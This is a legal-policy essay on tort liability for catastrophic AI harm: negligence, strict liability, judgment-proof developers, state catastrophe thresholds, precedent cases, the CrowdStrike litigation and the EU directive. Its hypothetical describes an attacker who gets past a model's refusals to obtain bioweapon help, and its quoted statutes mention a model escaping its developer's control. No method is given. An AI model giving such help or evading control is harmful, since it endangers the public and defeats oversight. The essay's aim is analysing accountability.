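# Tort law and catastrophic harm from advanced AI: can liability deter or compensate for the worst cases?

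## What tort law does, and why extreme harms strain it

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. Examples include a driver inattentively hitting a pedestrian and a surgeon leaving a sponge inside a patient. In the United States, state judges made most of these rules case by case, and the rules cover a new technology from its first use, whether or not a legislature has acted. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan observes that developers, the companies that train and release AI models, face very little ex ante regulation (rules that apply before harm occurs, such as required testing). He concludes that until this changes, tort law will be the main way AI is governed. Courts have begun to hear the first sizeable group of lawsuits over these models, including some about suicides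 that families blame on chatbots.

Each of those suits concerns one death. Extreme harm means mass death or billions of dollars in losses from an event such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, or a market collapse set off by AI agents (systems that pursue goals by acting with little direct supervision). The ordinary rules would apply to such an event, but they developed through cases about accidents such as car crashes and boiler explosions.

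Tort law aims to compensate people for harm and to deter it. A court compensates a plaintiff by ordering the defendant to pay compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the plaintiff's own losses, such as hospital bills, missed wages, a ruined house, and pain. Damages can also deter harm, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to prevent it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, explained this argument in economic terms to the podcast host Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The person a product hurts may be neither the developer who sold it nor the customer who used it, so its price leaves out the danger to that person unless the developer is liable.

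Liability matters most when the victims are not customers of the company that harmed them. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that customers will pay less for a product they can see is dangerous, which gives the seller some incentive to make it safer even without liability. A person who catches an engineered virus has no such influence over the company whose model helped design it.

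Deterrence and compensation can be achieved separately. A public fund compensates victims without deterring anyone, while a fine paid to the treasury deters harmful conduct but gives victims nothing. A proposal for extreme harms may therefore do well at one and badly at the other.

### The rules a court would apply

The default rule in tort law is negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a delivery driver reads a text message and knocks down a cyclist, who breaks a leg. The driver owed other road users a duty of care, breached it by looking at the phone, and caused a collision that would not otherwise have happened. The broken leg is the damage. Causation also includes proximate cause, which means the harm must be foreseeable enough, and closely enough connected to the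 carelessness, for a court to hold the defendant liable for it. Courts are reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the plaintiff's body or property.

The dispute is usually over breach, and the best-known test for it comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Under this test, a defendant is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If hiring an attendant for $10,000 would have eliminated a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $2 million accident, the owner should have done so, because the expected loss was $20,000.

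Hand's formula can be applied to extreme harms in principle, but the probability is hard to estimate. A one-in-100,000 chance of a trillion-dollar loss is an expected loss of $10 million, so a developer ought to take any precaution that costs less and removes the risk. Barges had been breaking loose for a long time when Hand wrote, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate their probability.

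Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. The keeper of a tiger pays for a mauling even if the cage met every standard. Shavell shows that negligence and strict liability produce the same level of care in a simple model where injurers can pay and courts set the standard correctly, but that they differ in how much of the risky activity people undertake. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it ignores their cost when deciding how much to produce. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents and adjusts its prices and output accordingly. Strict liability is also simpler for courts to apply, because they only have to measure the harm. Under negligence, they must also determine how much care would have been right, which is hard when developers themselves disagree about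 what makes a model safe.

American courts limit strict liability to a few categories. One is abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even with reasonable care. Blasting is the standard example. A contractor whose blast cracks a neighbour's foundations must pay for the damage, and the neighbour doesn't have to prove the contractor made a mistake. Whether training or releasing a powerful AI model belongs in this category is an open question. A judge would decide it, while juries decide whether a defendant breached its duty and how much it owes.

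Products liability covers harm from defective products. If a water heater ruptures because of a bad weld and floods a house, the manufacturer pays, even if its quality control was good. In most states, courts apply a standard closer to negligence to claims that a product's design was unsafe or its warnings inadequate. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release and a developer's purely internal use of a model among the AI cases that products liability may not cover.

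Finally, courts can award punitive damages, which are money added to compensation to punish and deter. A court might award them if the heater company's own tests had shown the tanks bursting and its managers had shipped them anyway to avoid the cost of a recall. Weil told Filan that current law requires malice or recklessness, not just ordinary carelessness, and that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

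### What counts as extreme

Most legislators who have defined catastrophe in numbers have settled on the same thresholds. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets them at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion (AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An earlier draft set the first threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but it had fallen to 50 by the time of a later Assembly analysis.

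New York made the same change. It dropped its original threshold of 100 people, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) follows California's definition almost word for word. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026 used the same two figures (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which was still in committee in mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

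The outlier is another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* reported that OpenAI backed the bill and its rival Anthropic opposed it. The bill has not passed, and it went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 (2026). Both SB 53 and SB 3444 mention CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, but harm involving such a weapon must still reach each bill's threshold for harm to people or property.

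| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 3444 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | 100 or more |
| Property loss | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
| How the harm must come about | In a single incident: the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; or, without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a human; or escapes its developer's or user's control | Through the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, or through conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it |
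| Fall in the value of shares | Does not count | No exclusion |
| What the definition is for | Duties to plan for such risks, publish safety documents and report incidents | A liability shield for developers that published safety documents and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly |

The last row matters more than the difference between 50 and 100. California's law adds duties at its threshold, whereas SB 3444 would end ordinary liability there, so a merely careless developer could owe damages for a smaller accident but nothing for a larger one.

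SB 53 also does not give victims a way to recover their losses. Only the state's attorney general can sue for its penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The law leaves existing remedies unchanged, so victims would still have to bring a tort claim.

A financial collapse fits these definitions poorly. Much of the damage in a crash is a fall in share prices, which California's definition excludes. If trading agents caused a crash without committing anything like a crime or escaping anyone's control, neither definition would cover it, however large the losses.

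### Who could pay

The statutory thresholds are also low compared with the events that worry people most. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule, so 50 deaths amount to a loss of roughly half a billion dollars. What tort law can do depends more on who could pay for a loss than on whether the loss passes a threshold.

Some developers could pay for some extreme harms themselves. According to Ramakrishnan, the leading AI companies and their cloud partners are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems. The richest of them could pay a billion-dollar judgment and stay in business, but a smaller firm might not survive one. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company just above that threshold could easily fail under such a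 judgment. When the developer can pay, tort law works about as well as it does for any large industrial accident.

Larger losses would exceed the developer's assets, though insurers or the state could still pay them. Weil told Filan that current policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, enough to cover about a thousand deaths at the regulators' figure. Tort awards for a death tend to be somewhat lower, so the same sum would cover slightly more deaths. He was unsure that this is a hard limit; his own paper had assumed a trillion dollars, and he would let developers prove that they could buy more cover. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, separates catastrophic losses that private insurers could still cover from those he calls strictly uninsurable. For the uninsurable ones he looks to government, which already backs private insurers for terrorism and indemnifies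 the nuclear industry. How much a government could pay depends on what it can tax and borrow, and on what voters will accept.

Nobody could compensate for even larger harms. A million deaths at $10 million each come to $10 trillion, and a disaster on that scale would damage the economy that had to supply the money. Human extinction is the most extreme case. Weil calls losses that no lawsuit could make good "practically non-compensable", but he also includes any harm too large for a plausible insurance policy. A government could pay for some of the harms in this wider category, at least in part.

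### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. This leaves victims without full compensation, and Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that it also weakens deterrence.

Let x be what a firm spends on care, which for an AI developer would include testing, security and the cost of delaying a release. Let p(x) be the probability of an accident at that level of spending. It falls as x rises, and each further dollar buys a smaller reduction. H is the harm if the accident happens. The cost to everyone, the firm included, is then

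x + p(x)·H

or the money spent on care plus the expected harm that remains. The best level of care for society is the x that makes this sum smallest. Under strict liability a firm with ample assets faces exactly the same sum, because it pays for its precautions and also pays H whenever the accident occurs. It chooses the right level of care out of self-interest.

Now give the firm assets of A, where A is less than H. A court may award H, but the firm can lose only what it has, so it minimises

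x + p(x)·min(H, A)

in which min(H, A) stands for whichever of the two is smaller. In Shavell's illustration, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 just like a liability of $30,000.

A firm that can't pay for all the harm it causes may take far too little care. Society gains from another dollar of precaution as long as it cuts expected harm by at least a dollar, but a firm whose assets are a hundredth of the harm saves only one cent in expected liability for each dollar of expected harm it prevents. Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the incentive from liability stops growing, so it is weakest relative to the harm in the worst cases. A developer with $50 billion has the same financial reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster as a $10 trillion one, if the two are equally likely and equally hard to prevent.

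The same cap also distorts the firm's earlier decision about whether to undertake the activity. The firm goes ahead if its benefit exceeds x + p(x)·A, but it should do so only if the benefit exceeds x + p(x)·H. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. For an AI company, the equivalent decision is whether to train or release a model.

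Such a firm is also unlikely to solve the problem by buying insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise have fallen on somebody else. Shavell found a smaller shortfall in care under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability completely under negligence. He considered remedies including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, direct safety regulation and criminal penalties, and saw a drawback in each.

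The formula with min(H, A) is simplified. It assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, so that a 1 percent chance of losing $100 is just as bad as losing $1 for certain, and that spending on care does not noticeably reduce the firm's assets. It also leaves out every motive except money. Executives care about their reputations and presumably about staying alive. Weil granted that a company that destroyed the world would destroy itself too, but argued that its own loss would still be tiny compared with everyone else's. The formula measures how much liability adds to those other motives.

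For AI developers, A is hard to estimate. Much of such a company's market value reflects expected future profits, and that value could vanish within days of a disaster, long before any court gave judgment. The assets available to victims may therefore be much smaller than the valuation suggests.

### Four difficulties

A plaintiff's first obstacle would be proof. After a biological attack, the victims would have to show what the model contributed, that the attacker would not have succeeded without it, and, in a negligence case, that the developer had been careless. Several companies may have handled the model before the harm occurred. Filan asked Weil about a case in which one firm trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. Weil thought the victims could potentially sue all three, with some states letting them collect the full sum from any one defendant and others only each defendant's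 share. Market collapses pose a different problem, because the loss may come from the interaction of many firms' agents, none of which did anything unusual on its own.

If the company is insolvent, even plaintiffs who win would divide what remained of it, and most of the award would go unpaid. Trout notes that liability is already limited in practice to what the defendant can pay, whether or not a statute sets a cap.

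Insurance is the usual remedy when a defendant cannot pay, but extreme harms may be uninsurable. Insurers prefer losses that are numerous, independent and well documented. Extreme AI harm has almost no claims history, and a single flaw in a widely used model could produce claims under thousands of policies at once. Trout believes insurers could cope with much of this by pooling their capacity and modelling the causes of accidents directly, as they do for nuclear plants, but he does not have the same confidence about the very largest losses.

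A catastrophe could also kill every plaintiff or bring down the legal system. No court would then order the company responsible to pay, so its expected payment for that part of the risk is zero. This is less than the p(x)·A given by the judgment-proof formula, which assumes that an insolvent company still loses everything it owns.

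## Two test cases under present law: a biological attack and a financial collapse

Suppose a man with some laboratory training spends four months questioning a commercial AI model. The model normally refuses to help with weapons, but he finds wording that gets past the refusals. With the model's help, he makes and releases a pathogen that kills 2,000 people. He has no money, so the victims' families sue the developer.

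Now suppose hundreds of banks and funds let AI agents trade for them, and most of these agents run on the same few models. A false news report leads some agents to sell. The falling prices lead other agents to sell too, and lenders call in loans. Within a week, investors, employers and pensioners have lost several hundred billion dollars, although no agent committed a crime or escaped anyone's control.

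Both sets of plaintiffs would probably have to prove negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. The families would have a difficult case but might win in some states. Most of the investors would probably lose on duty, the first element of negligence.

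### The attack: duty

Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded in a 2024 primer on large-scale AI damages for the research organisation RAND that a developer has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property (key findings reprinted in barnoldlaw, *AI Liability*, 2024). In this case, though, a criminal did the killing, and courts disagree about when a company must guard against other people's crimes.

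The developer would rely on two cases about fertiliser. In February 1993 terrorists set off a fertiliser bomb under the World Trade Center and killed six people. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the building, sued the manufacturers. It alleged that they could have made their ammonium nitrate non-detonable at nominal cost by mixing in another fertiliser, and that the method had been free for anyone to use since 1985. In *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, Judge Roth (1999), writing for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, nevertheless upheld the suit's pre-trial dismissal. She held that the manufacturers owed the Port Authority no duty, because the maker of a raw material that is harmless by itself need not stop a buyer from turning it into something dangerous, and a manufacturer need not prevent a criminal use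 wholly unrelated to the product's purpose.

New Jersey law makes an exception for misuse that a reasonable manufacturer would have anticipated from the industry's experience. Roth found that the exception did not apply. The Port Authority could point to one accidental explosion fifty years earlier, one bombing in the United States almost thirty years earlier and scattered attacks abroad. In her view, this history showed that the attack was only a remote possibility. New York law helped the Port Authority even less, because a manufacturer there may have no duty to prevent even foreseeable tampering. Roth cited a case in which a killer put cyanide in Tylenol capsules. The manufacturer had no duty to design against him, although someone had poisoned Tylenol the same way four years before.

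The other fertiliser case followed the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, which killed 168 people. The Los Angeles Times' *Cochran's Bombing Suit Is Dismissed* reported that 250 victims and survivors had accused ICI Explosives of selling explosive-grade ammonium nitrate without an ingredient that would have made it less volatile. They also lost. In 1998 the Tenth Circuit ruled that the bombing was an unforeseeable and independent crime, which broke the chain of causation (LexPlug's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc* summarises the ruling). The court reached this result even though the World Trade Center had been bombed two years before Oklahoma City.

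Judge Hoeveler agreed with Roth's decision but warned that experience might in time create new duties for manufacturers. Both rulings rested largely on the unforeseeability of the crime, which he called "a slender and temporal reed".

An AI developer would find it harder to call a biological attack unforeseeable. The RAND primer observes that people openly debate the misuse of advanced models and that several leading developers take significant precautions against it, both of which suggest that it is foreseeable. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to plan for a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. A developer that has published a plan for preventing such an attack will struggle to persuade a judge that nobody could have expected one. Its best reply is that no such attack has happened yet, which the primer accepts could count in the developer's favour.

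The families would rely on *United States of America, et al. vs. Maureen Stevens*. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died in 2001 after inhaling anthrax spores that someone had mailed to his workplace. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that the anthrax came from one of their laboratories and that lax security had let somebody take it. Justice Anstead (2008) held for a four-to-one majority of Florida's Supreme Court that a laboratory working with ultrahazardous material owes the general public a duty of reasonable care to stop others from taking and spreading it. The defendants had chosen to work with a substance that posed an enormous risk, and potential victims had virtually no way to protect themselves once it was loose. Under Florida law the duty of care grows with the risk and can include guarding against a stranger's crime.

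Unlike anthrax, fertiliser isn't deadly in storage. A model is more like fertiliser in this respect, because it can't infect anyone by itself. But the fertiliser makers lost control of their product when they sold it, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request or close an account at any time. The anthrax case fits best if the attacker stole the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that together make up the model) from a developer with poor security, and less well if he was an ordinary paying customer.

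Other states may not follow Florida. Justice Wells, dissenting, would have applied strict liability instead of negligence, but only for claims by people the laboratory should have recognised as likely to come into contact with the material. In Oklahoma, a party generally has no duty to anticipate a stranger's unforeseeable crimes, according to LexPlug's *Henry v. Merck & Co. Case Brief*. The RAND primer says that states may well split over AI misuse, as they have over guns.

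### The attack: breach

If the developer owed a duty, the families must next show that it was careless. One successful trick doesn't prove that, since a reasonably careful developer could also have missed it. The families would look for tests the developer skipped, internal warnings it ignored, or signs in the man's conversations that monitoring should have caught.

They would also compare the company with its rivals. If most developers take a precaution, according to the RAND primer, courts will usually treat a failure to take it as strong evidence of negligence. The primer's examples include evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, monitoring how customers use them, and protecting the weights from theft. But following industry custom is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working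 radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug companies supplied radios.

Calo points out that norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging, so a jury would have little settled practice to compare the developer's conduct with. The developer also holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan would let some plaintiffs reach a jury with no evidence of negligence beyond the model's bad behaviour, but courts have not adopted that rule for negligence claims against developers.

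The fertiliser cases also show that strong evidence of carelessness may never reach a jury. If a cheap additive would have stopped the fertiliser from exploding, the manufacturers might well have been negligent under Hand's formula from *Carroll Towing*. Roth never had to apply the formula, because she had already found that they owed no duty.

### The attack: causation

The families must then prove that the attack would probably have failed if the developer had taken proper care. Let p₀ be the attacker's chance of success without the help that a careful developer would have blocked, and p₁ his chance with that help. If he succeeds, and the help never hindered him, the probability that it made the difference is

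(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Civil courts require a claim to be more likely true than not, so the probability that the attack succeeded because of the help must exceed one half. This means the help must have more than doubled the attacker's chances. If it raised them from 10 to 15 percent, the probability is one third, and under the usual rule the families recover nothing. If it raised them from 10 to 25 percent, the probability is 60 percent, and they recover in full.

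The attacker's conversations with the model could provide better evidence than an estimate of this kind. They might show that he was stuck for six weeks until the model found his mistake. But the developer would answer that the attacker could have learned the same thing from a textbook or a rival's model, and the argument about rivals becomes more convincing as more models are able to help. If three careless developers offer the same assistance, each can argue that the attacker would have used another's model. Roth accepted a similar argument about warnings. The Port Authority had said that the manufacturers should have told their distributors to check buyers' purposes, and she agreed with the trial court that such determined terrorists might well have succeeded anyway.

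Even the anthrax case settled before the court decided whether poor laboratory security had caused Stevens's death. In July 2011, the United States asked the trial judge to end the suit, arguing among other things that its conduct was not the cause in fact of the death (United States, 2011). The government then settled for $2.5 million while denying negligence, shortly before the judge was due to either dismiss the case or send it to trial (PBS's *Government Settles Anthrax Suit for $2.5 million*).

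#### Tracing the attack to a model

What the families can prove depends heavily on how the attacker reached the model. If he used a hosted service, the families have a possible source of evidence, because the provider's servers can record the account, the time, each request and each answer. Once investigators identify the account, the families' lawyers can demand those records, though he may have used a false name and the provider may have deleted old conversations.

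There may be no record of an attacker's conversations with an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computer, and the developer doesn't see the conversations. If the attacker destroyed his computer, it may be impossible to tell which model he used, or whether he used one.

Recovering the computer would not settle the developer's liability either. The attacker may have been running a version of the model that one stranger had retrained on biology papers and another had stripped of its safeguards. The original developer could then argue, drawing on the fertiliser cases, that others had substantially altered its product after the model left its control. The families would answer that the developer should have expected such changes when it published the weights. The RAND primer advises developers to release dangerous systems in ways that minimise the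 chance of third parties removing the safeguards.

Open weights do have one advantage as evidence. If investigators recover the attacker's questions and the exact model file, independent experts can run the same questions again and check whether the original version of the model would have refused them. A hosted model may have changed several times since the attack, and only its developer might still have the old version.

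American courts have sometimes helped plaintiffs who can't identify which defendant hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948, two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man and a pellet hit him in the eye. The court held both liable unless one could prove the pellet was not his. California later let people harmed by the drug DES recover from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. The families might not be able to use either rule. They would have to show that each developer they sued had been careless, and AI models, unlike DES pills, are not interchangeable because their abilities and safeguards differ.

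#### Does the crime break the chain?

Even if the families overcome all this and prove that the deaths would not have happened without the model's help, the developer will argue that the terrorist's decision to kill was the proximate cause. Roth accepted this argument too, holding that the World Trade Center bombers' acts had broken the chain of causation.

According to the RAND primer, most American courts instead generally hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else to cause harm if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it, although some require the misuse to have been especially foreseeable. The reasoning is that a crime can't excuse conduct that was careless because it risked that crime. For example, a hotel with broken locks is careless because burglars could get in, so a burglary doesn't excuse the hotel.

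An Alaskan court reached a similar result in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund*, where thieves blew up a store of explosives to hide their theft. According to LexPlug's summary, there had been earlier break-ins, and the court did not consider the thieves' conduct extraordinary enough to relieve the owner of liability. That was a strict-liability claim, so it does not directly control a negligence suit, but the court's view of causation would help the families. In a state that follows the foreseeability test, I would not expect the terrorist's crime to defeat their claim by itself. It might do so in New York, where a company may have no duty to prevent even foreseeable misuse.

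### The attack: damage

Damage is the easiest element for the families to prove. Every American state has a statute that lets close relatives sue over a wrongful death. For 2,000 deaths, damages would total $20 billion at the regulators' figure of $10 million each, or $5 billion at the $2.5 million that Stevens's family received. The RAND primer warns that a developer could face suits in many states under different rules, and that the cost and risk of fighting them would create strong pressure to settle.

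Many other people would lose money without falling ill. A restaurant that closes for three months because its customers are afraid to go out loses income, even though the pathogen has not injured its owner or damaged the building. This lost income is pure economic loss, the same kind of loss that accounts for nearly all the harm in the market collapse.

### The collapse: duty

American courts generally hold that people have no duty to avoid carelessly causing strangers purely financial loss. The classic case is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint*. A repair yard damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had hired the ship lost the use of the ship for two weeks. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that the company could not recover that loss, because the propeller belonged to someone else. In 1985 a federal appeals court applied the same rule after two ships collided near New Orleans and spilled a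 toxic chemical. The authorities closed the waterway, and marinas, seafood businesses and shipping companies sued for lost income. The court rejected the claims of those that had suffered no physical damage to their own property.

Judges worry that financial harm has no natural stopping point. Closing a waterway hurts fishing boats, then the restaurants that buy their fish, then the restaurants' suppliers. Some of the loss is also only a transfer between businesses, since customers who can't reach one restaurant may eat at another. Both concerns apply strongly to a market crash, in which millions of people lose money and anyone who sold early or bought at the bottom may gain.

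There are exceptions. In 1985 New Jersey's Supreme Court let the airline People Express sue over a railway-yard fire that had forced it to evacuate its terminal at Newark, because the airline belonged to a small, identifiable group that the defendants could have expected to harm. Investors all over the world are not such a group. Fraud is another exception, but it requires deliberate deception.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty of care so that people can recover for economic injury when a model's conduct resembles a serious wrong by a human. This would help if the agents had spread false rumours or manipulated prices. But in the hypothetical collapse they merely sold shares in response to falling prices, which human traders do legally every day.

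Unlike other investors, the banks and funds that bought the agents have contracts with the suppliers. They could sue for breach, but the contract may limit what they can recover. A commentator in Security Management says that most cybersecurity vendors' contracts expressly exclude or cap damages of this kind. If AI suppliers use similar terms, their customers could recover only a small part of their losses.

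### The collapse: breach, causation and damage

Even an investor allowed to sue would struggle to identify a careless act. Each fund may have tested its own agent and found nothing wrong, since the danger appeared only when hundreds of agents traded together. The developer of a widely used model is a more promising defendant. It knew, or could have learned, how many customers used the model for trading, and it could have tested how the model behaves when many copies trade in the same market.

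Causation is also easier to prove against the developer than against any one fund. Suppose 300 agents sold, and selling by any 200 of them would have set off the crash. Removing any one agent would not have prevented the crash, so no fund's agent was a necessary cause. Courts sometimes get around this by asking whether a defendant was a substantial factor in the harm, but a fund responsible for one three-hundredth of the selling could plausibly argue that it was not. But if 250 of the agents ran on one developer's model, the crash would not have happened without that model, because only 50 agents would have sold.

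The numbers are rarely this clear in real crashes. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered, an event known as the flash crash. Staff at the two federal market regulators emphasised one large automated sale of futures contracts in their report that September. In 2015 federal prosecutors charged a trader based near London with contributing to the crash by placing fake orders. A jury in the hypothetical case would face the same kind of dispute over what caused the crash, with many more firms blaming one another.

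The investors would also have to prove how much they lost. An investor who didn't sell before prices recovered may have lost nothing, and part of any lasting fall might have happened without the agents.

### What happened after the CrowdStrike outage

The nearest real comparison is an outage with a much simpler cause. On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Because one update caused the outage, nobody had to work out which of several hundred programs was to blame. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* puts the cost to affected companies at an estimated $5.4 billion.

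Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and estimates it lost more than $500 million, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). United cancelled about 1,500. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reported that CrowdStrike and Microsoft attribute Delta's slow recovery to its outdated computer systems and its refusal of help. So even with a single faulty update, the parties disagree about how much of the loss it caused.

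Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, and CrowdStrike filed its own suit against Delta. According to ch-aviation, CrowdStrike argued that Delta's tort claims were improper under Georgia law and that its subscription agreement authorised it to update Delta's systems. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of the case continue, including claims of gross negligence and computer trespass (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). In her ruling, quoted by Gizmodo, she wrote that Delta had specifically alleged that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error.

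Her decision doesn't mean that Delta is likely to win. A Georgia court can dismiss a complaint at this stage only if it is certain that no claim could succeed (Transportation Today, *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*).

The contract may matter more than fault. A lawyer for CrowdStrike said in August 2024 that its liability should be less than $10 million (Associated Press, *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame*, 2024), about 2 percent of what Delta says it lost. Many American courts refuse to enforce a contractual cap on liability if the company was grossly negligent, which is more serious than ordinary carelessness. Delta's gross-negligence claim could therefore be worth far more than its claim for breach of contract.

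Two years after the outage, no court had decided who was to blame. The parties were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike (2026) filed its report for the quarter ending April 30, 2026, and AJC described the dispute as pending that June.

People without a CrowdStrike contract have done worse. Airline passengers sued the company for negligence and public nuisance. A trial judge dismissed their case in June 2025, and a federal appeals court affirmed on May 20, 2026. The trial judge relied on a federal law that displaces state claims about airline services, so the decision does not show how passengers would have fared under the economic-loss rule. CrowdStrike's shareholders sued under securities law, which requires proof of intent to deceive or something close to it. A judge dismissed their case in January 2026, and CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* records that they did not appeal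 in time.

By the end of April 2026, CrowdStrike had recorded about $196 million in expenses from the incident and related matters, including lawyers' fees, after subtracting expected insurance payments. That is less than 4 percent of the estimated cost to the affected companies. The company described its settlement offers, apart from packages of concessions to customers, as immaterial and said insurance would cover them entirely. A verdict for Delta could change these figures considerably, but so far the people and businesses harmed by the outage have borne most of its cost.

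### What California and Europe have changed

Some American bills would limit developers' liability in return for safety duties. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, instead bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault.

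AB 316 would do little for the families, since the developer's main argument is that a human terrorist caused the deaths. It is more relevant to the collapse, where a fund might otherwise argue that its AI agent decided to sell. But the investors would still have to overcome the economic-loss rule.

The European Union has gone further for physical harm. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. Axios expects the directive to make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. It applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover older ones.

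| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Death and physical injury | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the data are used for professional purposes |
| Pure economic loss | No |
| Losses of companies | No, only people can claim |

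The directive could help European relatives of the attack's victims. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A third party's contribution to the harm, such as a terrorist's, does not reduce the developer's liability. The directive also drops an option in the 1985 rules that let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for a series of identical defects. Germany had set its cap at €85 million.

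The relatives would still have to show that the model was defective. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, and a developer could argue that dangerous instructions are only information. The relatives would reply that the software is the product and the failed safeguard is its defect. Courts have not yet decided this question. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which could exclude some open-weight models.

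The directive offers almost nothing to investors harmed by the market collapse, because it does not cover pure economic loss. They would have to rely on each country's own law of negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure for high-risk systems and presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The outcome would therefore depend on where investors sued. German law generally gives no damages for financial loss caused by carelessness alone. French law has no such general bar, but it still requires proof that the defendant's fault directly caused the loss.

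## The case for strict liability and early punitive damages

Gabriel Weil would let the families in the biological attack recover without proving that the developer was careless. He would also make developers pay for the risk of such an attack before one happened, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same flaw. Weil (2024) set out this plan in a draft titled *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which he has since retitled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk that February with the same main parts, including compulsory insurance.

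### Why collect before the disaster

AI developers keep much of the profit from a risky release, while outsiders bear most of the danger. Weil gave Filan the example of a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion. At the regulators' figure of $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. The release is a good bet for the company but a bad one for the world, unless customers and others gain at least $30 billion that the company doesn't collect.

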